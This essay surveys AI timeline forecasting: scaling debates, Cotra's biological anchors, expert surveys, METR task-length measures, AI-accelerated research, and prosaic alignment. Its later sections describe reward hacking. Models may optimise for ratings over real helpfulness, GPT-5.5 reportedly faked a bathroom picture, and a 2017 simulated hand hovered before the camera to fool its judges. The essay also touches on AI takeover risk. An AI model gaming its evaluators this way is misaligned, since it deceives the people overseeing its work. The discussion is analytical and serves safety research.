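His reason was that models generalize much worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours, memorizes every technique and wins contests, while the other practices for 100 hours and does nearly as well. He thought the second would probably have the better career, and that today's models are like a more extreme version of the first. He suggested that companies make this worse by building practice tasks that resemble the tests they want their models to do well on. In a later post he added that scaling current methods would keep bringing improvements, but that something important would still be missing.

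This counts as a revision under the rule above, since he said openly that his view had changed, and it makes a prediction. At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, training compute takes nearly three years to grow a hundredfold, so the forecast can't be proved wrong before late 2028. But the first year's results already cast some doubt on it. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold, and models went from winning student contests to settling problems that professionals had been unable to solve for decades. It would be strange not to call this a transformation, at least in mathematics.

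Sutskever said that research would matter more than scale, not that AI would stop improving. The results of 2026 don't show whether research or scale produced them. OpenAI attributes Astra to years of research together with large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment.

Sara Hooker, who used to lead the AI company Cohere's research lab, went further in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025). She argued that the link between compute and performance has become too unreliable to plan around, and that small models now regularly beat much larger ones. A standard example is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion weights. Within a year, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights outperformed it on public tests.

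Comparing Llama 3 with Falcon by size alone exaggerates the saving in compute. Llama 3 had about a twentieth of Falcon's weights but trained on over four times as much text. The rule of 6 FLOP per weight per token puts its training compute at about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a fifth of Falcon's 4 × 10²⁴. A fivefold saving in a year is still large, and it supports Hooker's view that good data and methods can substitute for size. It doesn't show that size has stopped helping, because developers can apply the same data and methods to a large model too.

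The freelance projects are a rough test of whether larger models still do better. In July the Center for AI Safety found that Fable 5 completed about twice as many projects as Opus 4.8, a cheaper model from the same company. In November, Fable 5.2 again scored about twice as high as the cheaper Opus 5.5, which scored around 21 percent. If the higher price reflects a larger model, then size still helped a lot on messy, varied work. The difference would not show on tests where both models score near the maximum, which may be one reason scaling can seem to have stopped working to people who watch those tests.

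Hooker's claim has held up best as advice. A university or a small company can do useful work with small models, and a government that regulates AI only by training compute will miss some capable systems. The results of 2026 give little support for using the claim to argue that AI will soon stop improving.

### Brooks keeps score

Most of these disputes would be easier to settle if more people wrote down what they expected to happen and by when. Rodney Brooks did so in 2018 with predictions about self-driving cars, space travel, robotics and AI, and he promised to review them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he judged that they had held up well and that he had been, if anything, slightly too optimistic.

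Brooks is right about robots. In 2018 he predicted that no laboratory would show a robot finding its way around an ordinary cluttered home before 2026. In August 2026 he reported in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that none had. He also predicted that no robot would give old people physical help with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. He has already scored that prediction as correct because nobody has reliably demonstrated even one of those tasks.

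Brooks scores himself more generously on language models. He counts his prediction about the next big thing "beyond deep learning" as correct because language models took that place in 2023, though he admits he had no idea it would be them. Yet the same scorecard describes them as built on deep networks with many more layers. Counting the prediction as correct is a small case of moving the goalposts, because it ignores the words "beyond deep learning", which made the prediction skeptical.

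Brooks did the opposite with driverless taxis. He had predicted that taxis with no human help would not operate in 50 of the largest US cities before 2028. In August he began to count services such as Waymo's, in which remote staff can advise a car. This makes his prediction easier to disprove, so his critics have little reason to object.

Brooks also has a category called "hemming and hawing", for cases where something seems to have arrived early but isn't what its makers promised. The category is reasonable for self-driving taxis, since they do have remote staff and the companies said little about them. It is also risky, because a skeptic who decides afterward what counts as the real thing can always claim to have been right.

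In 2025 Brooks added five predictions for the ten years to January 2036. One is that useful language models will have a lot of mechanism around them to keep them boxed in. He writes that a language model gives "something that sounds like an answer", and recalls ChatGPT inventing plausible names for library functions that didn't exist. In his view, more training doesn't necessarily help, but boxing a model in does. He cites coding assistants as real progress in a high-impact but narrow field. Within the year, one of the models behind such assistants was also working on floor plans and the physics of black holes, so "narrow" no longer fits. His prediction about mechanism looks more accurate so far if a proof checker or a second agent that criticizes drafts counts as a box, but he hasn't said what would count.

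One of Brooks's older predictions is close to Sutton's objection. He wrote in 2018 that no AI system would have "an ongoing existence" at the level of a mouse before 2030, meaning an existence in which each day is not a repeat of the last. An agent that keeps notes for months might have an ongoing existence in this sense, and one whose weights keep changing would fit the description better. Brooks has not said how he would recognize the level of a mouse, and nobody else can score the prediction unless he does so before 2030.

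## From growing compute to dates for dangerous AI

If what AI can do depends on compute, then the question of when general AI will arrive is partly a matter of arithmetic. The arithmetic needs three premises:

1. Ability follows effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms.
2. Effective compute grows at a known rate.
3. Human-level ability needs some finite amount of it.

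Suppose the largest model so far used C₀, human-level ability needs N, and effective compute grows by a factor of g each year. The wait is then

years = log(N / C₀) / log(g).

GPT-3, which appeared in May 2020, took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Starting from there, two guesses about N and two about g give very different dates:

| Effective compute needed | Tenfold growth a year | One doubling every two years |
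|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 6.5 years (late 2026) | 43 years (2063) |
| 10³⁵ FLOP | 11.5 years (late 2031) | 76 years (2096) |

The right-hand column is roughly Moore's law with no extra spending and no better algorithms. The middle column is closer to what happened. When training compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months, effective compute grows about 14-fold a year.

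When compute grows fast, uncertainty about N has little effect on the date. An error of a factor of 100,000 moves the date by five years in the middle column and by 33 years in the other. But growth this fast probably can't last, because companies would run out of money and chips. Suppose tenfold annual growth lasts six years and then slows to one doubling every two years. If N is 10³⁰ FLOP, reaching it takes about three more years after that. If N is 10³⁵, it takes almost 37. Someone who reasons this way should expect general AI either fairly soon or much later, with a lower chance per year in between.

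The third premise depends on the scaling hypothesis. If general AI needs a part that nobody has invented, no amount of compute will be enough for existing methods, and the timing depends on when someone invents that part. The first premise is questionable because compute predicts loss much better than it predicts abilities. So the formula gives a date only to someone who already accepts its premises, and it still needs a value for N.

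### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, tried to estimate N from biology. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) is about transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra started from how much the human brain computes, because the brain is the only generally intelligent system we know of.

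Her central estimate for the brain was 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. She allowed an artificial system ten times as much, 10¹⁶, because people's designs would probably be cruder than evolution's. To estimate how many weights such a system would have, she noted that neural networks typically do between 1 and 100 operations per weight each time they run, and that a system has to run between once every ten seconds and ten times a second to keep up with human speech and reactions. These ranges give 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ weights, and she centered her estimate on 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of connections in a brain.

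The compute needed for training is then

N = F · H · n.

F is the compute the system uses per second of its experience, and n is the number of training examples, which grows with the number of weights. H, the effective horizon length, is how much experience it takes to measure whether the system did well. For a model that predicts text, this is very little. For a system learning to run a company, testing a single strategy might take years of experience. If F is 10¹⁶ and n is 10¹⁵, N is 10³¹ FLOP with a horizon of one second and 10³⁸ FLOP with a horizon of about four months.

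Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. She also thought systems with short horizons could do a lot of useful work. Her example was a customer service program. Developers would train a language model on internet text, train it further on transcripts of real calls, and then improve it by reinforcement learning on people's ratings. She wrote this in July 2020, two years before OpenAI made ChatGPT in a similar way.

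She combined six hypotheses about N:

| Anchor | Assumption | Her weight |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after months or years | 15% |
| Lifetime | As much compute as a brain uses while growing up, about 10²⁴ FLOP before adjustments | 5% |
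| Genome | As many weights as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | As much compute as all our ancestors' nervous systems used, about 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |

According to Epoch AI's summary of the model, the remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that all six estimates are much too low. Cotra then used trends in spending, chip prices and algorithms to estimate how much effective compute a developer could afford in each future year. In the model, the chance of transformative AI by a given year is the chance that N is below the amount a developer could afford that year.

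The model gave about a 15 percent chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050. *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) restates these figures and moves Cotra's own median to 2040. One reason was that she now required less of the AI. It could be unable to run a company as long as it could automate AI research, because that could bring about the rest. Writing and testing code also gives quick feedback. She had also come to think that training with short horizons might be enough, and scaling had kept working for two more years.

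### Objections to estimates based on the brain

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in December 2021 that brains and computers use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs tells us little about how much the other needs. Scott Alexander reviews the dispute in his Astral Codex Ten essay *Biological Anchors*. Chess supports Yudkowsky's objection, since a modern program could have matched Kasparov with far less compute than Deep Blue used. The compute needed for a given level of chess depended on what programmers knew, so nobody could have worked it out by studying Kasparov's brain. Cotra's model lets algorithms improve, but only at a steady rate, and a new method could reduce N suddenly.

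The economist David Roodman reviewed a draft of Cotra's biological anchors report in April 2020. His main criticism, quoted in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, was of its "ecumenical" approach. Mixing hypotheses is reasonable when we don't know which is right, but the compute estimates here span 17 orders of magnitude, and the median depends on weights that Cotra chose by judgment. Doubling the weight on the evolution hypothesis, and reducing the weight on short horizons to match, would give a much later date from the same biological evidence.

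The simplest form of the lifetime anchor has since failed. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or 20 times what a brain uses in growing up, and it was not transformative. Cotra had expected this because GPT-3 was already close to the lifetime figure, and she had shifted weight away from such low values.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander judges that Cotra was right about most of what her critics disputed, including scaling, but that her date was still about twenty years too late. One likely cause is her assumption that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. Halving every two and a half years gives a 16-fold gain over ten years. Halving every eight months, the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated for language models, gives a gain of about 33,000-fold, which is a difference of more than three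 orders of magnitude. This error had little to do with brains, so criticizing the biology could not have shown that the date was too late.

### Who moved in 2023

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, publicly changed their minds in the spring and summer of 2023, though neither did so because of a calculation like Cotra's.

Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely. He told the New York Times he had thought that AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", and he now suggested 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. For much of his career he had assumed that making networks more like brains would make them better. Large language models persuaded him that the usual training method might already be better than whatever the brain does, because they stored far more knowledge than any person in perhaps a hundredth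 as many connections. Models can also pool their learning in a way that brains can't, because a thousand copies can each learn from different data and then share the changes to their weights.

Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that he and others had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could come within a few years or decades. ChatGPT's command of language had surprised him. He thought that models still lacked deliberate, step-by-step reasoning, but he was no longer confident that adding it would take long, and the first reasoning models appeared the next year.

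Their change of mind is evidence, since both knew the methods very well and neither gained anything by admitting the mistake. But they were reacting to the same few models everyone else had seen, so their change of mind isn't an independent measurement.

Forecasts from larger groups shifted too. Grace and colleagues, whose forecasts of milestones such as writing essays and folding laundry held up fairly well overall, also asked by what year AI would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. They asked the same about automating every occupation.

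| Survey | Researchers | Every task | Every occupation | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |

In the six years to 2022, which included GPT-3, the first date moved by one year. In the following year, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, it moved by 13 years. The researchers apparently reacted much more to systems they could try themselves than to published scaling curves. Their answers are also unreliable. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply can do every job, yet the researchers put the two events about 70 years apart.

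### Would the experts have said the same anyway?

Branwen was harsher about expert opinion in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). He wrote that AI researchers had no coherent model of how progress happens and mainly wanted to calm the public and stay respectable. He considered their comments on risk meaningless because the researchers would have said the same things in public whether or not the hypothesis was right.

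This claim is about how much an expert's reassurance should change our beliefs. Suppose 90 percent of experts would call the danger remote if scaling could not lead to general AI, and 80 percent would still call it remote if scaling could. Someone who began with even odds and heard one expert's reassurance should then be only 53 percent confident that scaling cannot lead to general AI. If both figures were 90 percent, the reassurance should not change their odds.

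The charge fits some of what experts said in the 2010s. Ng used the line about overpopulation on Mars in two successive years, and it did not depend on any result. The surveys also partly support Branwen. Respondents in 2016 did not have to defend their answers in public, and the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly. That is hard to reconcile with the tone of most public reassurances at the time.

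But experts gave reasons as well as reassurances, and we can check those reasons whatever the experts' motives. Ng's point about machine translation was a real result, though it became weaker as translation improved. Etzioni named a test that software could pass, and Brooks gave dates. Many experts also changed what they said after 2022, which they would not have done if they were following fixed scripts. Branwen's standard also applies to people who raise the alarm. If someone would have warned of imminent danger in 2010, 2020 and 2026, we learn just as little from their warning now.

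### Task length as a substitute for compute

By 2025, many forecasters were tracking what models could do instead of how much compute went into them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks a model can complete by how long they take a skilled person. A model's 80 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds four times out of five.

Greenblatt (2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*) estimated that METR's measure doubled about every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. In May 2026 METR gave a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Reaching a working month of 167 hours would take almost six more doublings. A model would get there in the summer of 2028 if each doubling took 135 days, and in the autumn of 2029 if each took 210 days.

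Like the calculation with compute, this one has a measured rate and an unknown requirement. Only the units differ, and hours of work are at least closer to what people care about than FLOP are. But someone still has to decide whether replacing a programmer takes a horizon of a month, a year or something else. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call this a huge weakness and doubt that any finite horizon has to correspond to replacing a programmer. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. Their forecasting model used task length to set the effective compute needed for an automated coder, an AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant firing all its human software engineers. So the model still relied on compute, but it estimated the requirement from task length, where Cotra had used the brain.

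They came to prefer a third measure, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's own programmers. They assume that this factor minus one doubles at a steady rate. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, the factor minus one is 0.5. Three doublings bring it to 4, which makes programmers five times as fast.

As these measurements came in, forecasters mostly moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024, later in 2025, and earlier again in the first months of 2026, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026). In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on numerical measures was running at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised that figure to about 75 percent. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder had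 moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The largest revision came in November 2026, after a team from METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. The team examined compute, staffing, staff surveys, and test results for released and unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

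*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling the growth rate of effective compute takes much more than twice as much research work. If training compute and better algorithms each contributed half of past growth, and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total rate. Inventing better algorithms takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of invention grows with the square root of the work, so tripling it requires nine times as much work. Cotra's range is 4 to 9 times, which she raises to about 10 because the easiest ideas are found first. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times. Cotra compares such a speed-up to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for each day outside. If the effect keeps compounding, she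 writes, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is about 2 to the power of 0.8. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a speed-up by November. All of them now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Their methods give these dates for the superhuman researcher:

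| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in models' research judgment | July to September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of their earlier model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker support than it looks, because nearly all the evidence comes from one company in one year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists the limits of METR's estimate. The speed-up could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how one analyzes the tests, and it falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Using 1.4 instead of 2 would lower the part due to AI from 1.7 to about 1.3. Most of the tests have clear answers, unlike much real work. Anthropic also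 removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80 percent.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes that dates back to 2024. Progress in OpenAI's models roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited that to AI doing research, because agents were not good enough yet. Anthropic's models show a similar single doubling in late 2025, which might be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later. If so, it happens once and doesn't cause further speedups. METR partly allows for this, since it thinks causes other than AI-driven research probably mattered more in late 2025. If reasoning training explains the doubling, progress in 2027 should continue steadily at the new speed,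 whereas AI-driven research would make it keep accelerating.

Patel (2026) gives less weight to any one measurement. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. His main reason is mathematics, where models went from unreliable four-digit addition in 2023 to the Navier–Stokes solution in 2026. Toby Ord had objected that models prove things without asking deep questions or founding new fields. Patel answers that this matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because a company can find a training recipe by trying a great many combinations of known ideas, without knowing why the recipe works. He suggests that the transformer was such a combination and that researchers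 could have found it two years earlier.

One weakness in comparing AI research to mathematics is that AI research may be slow to grade, even if the grading is easy. A computer can check a proof in seconds or minutes, but finding out whether a training method works at full scale requires paying for a large run. If grading is slow for this reason, the supply of compute limits how fast even a tireless researcher can work.

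Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median estimate of 2040 for full automation, largely because he doubts that better software alone can drive a rapid feedback loop. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that, within the next three years, AI with a roughly fixed supply of compute and data will improve itself by many orders of magnitude. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 percent. He expects that once AI does all the research, present weaknesses such as the need for so much data will soon disappear. Despite his later date, Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and have robots fold laundry at about human speed.

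Inventions like the transformer matter to this disagreement because their advantage grows with scale, so some of the apparent gains from better software would stop if compute stopped growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this makes a runaway loop less likely, but he thinks the effect is small because companies probably compare each new method with one from a few months earlier, at nearly the same scale. He asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

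A broader group of forecasters expects a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's forecasts, collected in April and May, of when AI will outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least nine tenths of the tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and experts gave a 25 percent chance that it would happen by 2039. Without that assumption, the experts' forecasts reach a 50 percent chance somewhere in the late 2050s.

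Part of the gap comes from the question the panel was asked. An AI could replace AI researchers years before it outdoes nine tenths of professionals in every office job, including jobs people learn mostly by working with the same clients for years. The panel also answered six months before METR's report, and its short-term forecasts already looked too low. Its experts had predicted that the longest 80 percent time horizon at the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours, and Mythos came within about 20 minutes of that before the survey closed.

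Cotra's original method of dividing a requirement by a growth rate has almost disappeared from these forecasts. The AI Futures Project keeps effective compute as the scale of its model but now relies on how much AI speeds up research. Patel relies on the same speed-up and on results in mathematics. The panel's members give judgments based on everything they know. Compute matters most to Erdil, who thinks it slows progress. For the others, the growth of compute explains past progress, but the forecast for the next few years depends on whether AI can now advance with less of it.

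### From an earlier date to a danger

The narrowness argument concludes that general AI is too remote to plan for. An earlier date removes that reason for inaction, but it doesn't show that the systems will do harm. The two questions multiply:

chance of disaster by year T = chance of general AI by T × chance of disaster if it arrives.

Suppose general AI, once built, has a 5 percent chance of leading to disaster, as in the surveys. If new evidence raises the chance of general AI by 2035 from 10 to 60 percent, the chance of a disaster that follows from it rises from 0.5 to 3 percent. The surveyed researchers seem to have reasoned this way between 2022 and 2023, when their dates for general AI moved 13 years earlier but their median probability of an extremely bad outcome did not change.

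METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also distinguishes between moving fast toward dangerous systems and already having them. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the company might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold for automated research.

The second factor does depend on how general AI arrives, though, and the route Sutton recommended has a drawback. He advised researchers to build in methods of learning and leave out the contents, so nobody writes down what the system knows or tends to pursue. A hand-built system may also go wrong, but its designers can at least read its rules. In a learned system, many different settings of the weights fit the same training data, so a model with the goal of helping its users and one with the goal of getting high ratings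 may behave identically as long as helpfulness earns the ratings. Their behavior differs once the second finds a way to get the rating without doing the work, as when GPT-5.5 faked its picture of the bathroom.

This also weakens the separate argument that AI has no goals or intentions of its own. Brooks was right in 2014 that deep learning doesn't make a network want anything. But companies have since used reinforcement learning to train models that pursue a task for hours, work around obstacles and try again. For safety, what such a model does when someone interferes with its task matters more than whether it wants something.

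Shorter timelines also leave less time to make AI safe. The safety advocates of 2014 who thought this work would take several decades also expected human-level AI to be a long way off, so the two schedules roughly matched. If human-level AI arrives in five years and the work still takes twenty, the work will finish fifteen years too late. Bengio told the Senate that a five-year timeline would be especially worrying for this reason. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to make a superhuman researcher trustworthy, and call for a pause or at least a much slower pace.

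Some features of scaling make the second factor smaller. Companies that scale up a method build weaker versions first, so researchers can find a fault while it is still harmless. For example, they could study GPT-2 before anyone had GPT-3. A secret breakthrough by a lone researcher would give no such warning. This reassurance is only partial, because particular abilities can still appear suddenly and companies now keep their strongest models internal for months before the public sees them. It would weaken further if AI compressed years of research into months.

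Scaling also needs scarce equipment. Governments can count large data centers more easily than people working on algorithms, and a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips. That gives governments something to regulate, but it also makes forecasts unreliable. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* warned in 2022 that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan might well hit the island's fragile chip factories, which would set back progress in chips by at least several years and make forecasts of general AI by 2029 worthless. Controlling chips also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If algorithms keep halving the compute needed every eight months, a model that takes a giant data center today will take a thousandth as much compute in less than seven years.

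### Prosaic alignment

If the scaling hypothesis is right, people who worry about AI at least know what to work on. Paul Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley, made this argument in the 2016 essay *Prosaic AI alignment*. Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do what its developers and users want. Many people in the field thought this work had to wait, or had to be very abstract, because nobody knew what general AI would look like. Christiano replied that people might build it with existing methods, without discovering anything new about the nature of intelligence. He called this prosaic AI. If it was a serious possibility, researchers could start on alignment at once by experimenting with ordinary neural networks. He thought this work was especially urgent because prosaic AI could come soon, before people were prepared. Even if general AI turned out to need new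 ideas, the work would probably still be useful.

In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed what such work could look like. They wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to define by formula but easy to recognize. A person watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one. A second network learned to give each clip a score r, such that the chance of the person's preferring clip A to clip B was

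e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

If A scores one point higher than B, the person should prefer A 73 percent of the time. The robot then learned to get high scores through reinforcement learning. It needed about 900 comparisons to learn the backflip, which took a person less than an hour. OpenAI later used the same technique to turn GPT-3 into a model that follows instructions and then to make ChatGPT.

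So Christiano was right that researchers could begin early, and the technique carried over from a toy robot to models thousands of times larger. But it kept its main weakness, which is that the second network learns what people approve of, and this can differ from what is good when they can't check the work. In one of the 2017 experiments, a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. This fooled the people judging the clips, and the researchers had to add thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to see. Such a trick would be much harder to notice in a long proof or a year's research.

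The argument for prosaic alignment depends on the same premise as the argument for early dates. If Sutton is right that systems that never stop learning will replace today's models, a safety technique that relies on testing a model and then freezing it will need rethinking. Anyone who expects a longer wait because of Sutton's view should therefore also expect less of today's safety work to carry over.

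Christiano is still worried, despite having a method to work on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a 1 in 3 chance that within a year AI will be powerful enough to overthrow a government, and an even chance of disaster if companies develop AI as fast as they can. He wants them to stop improving their algorithms until security and alignment have caught up.
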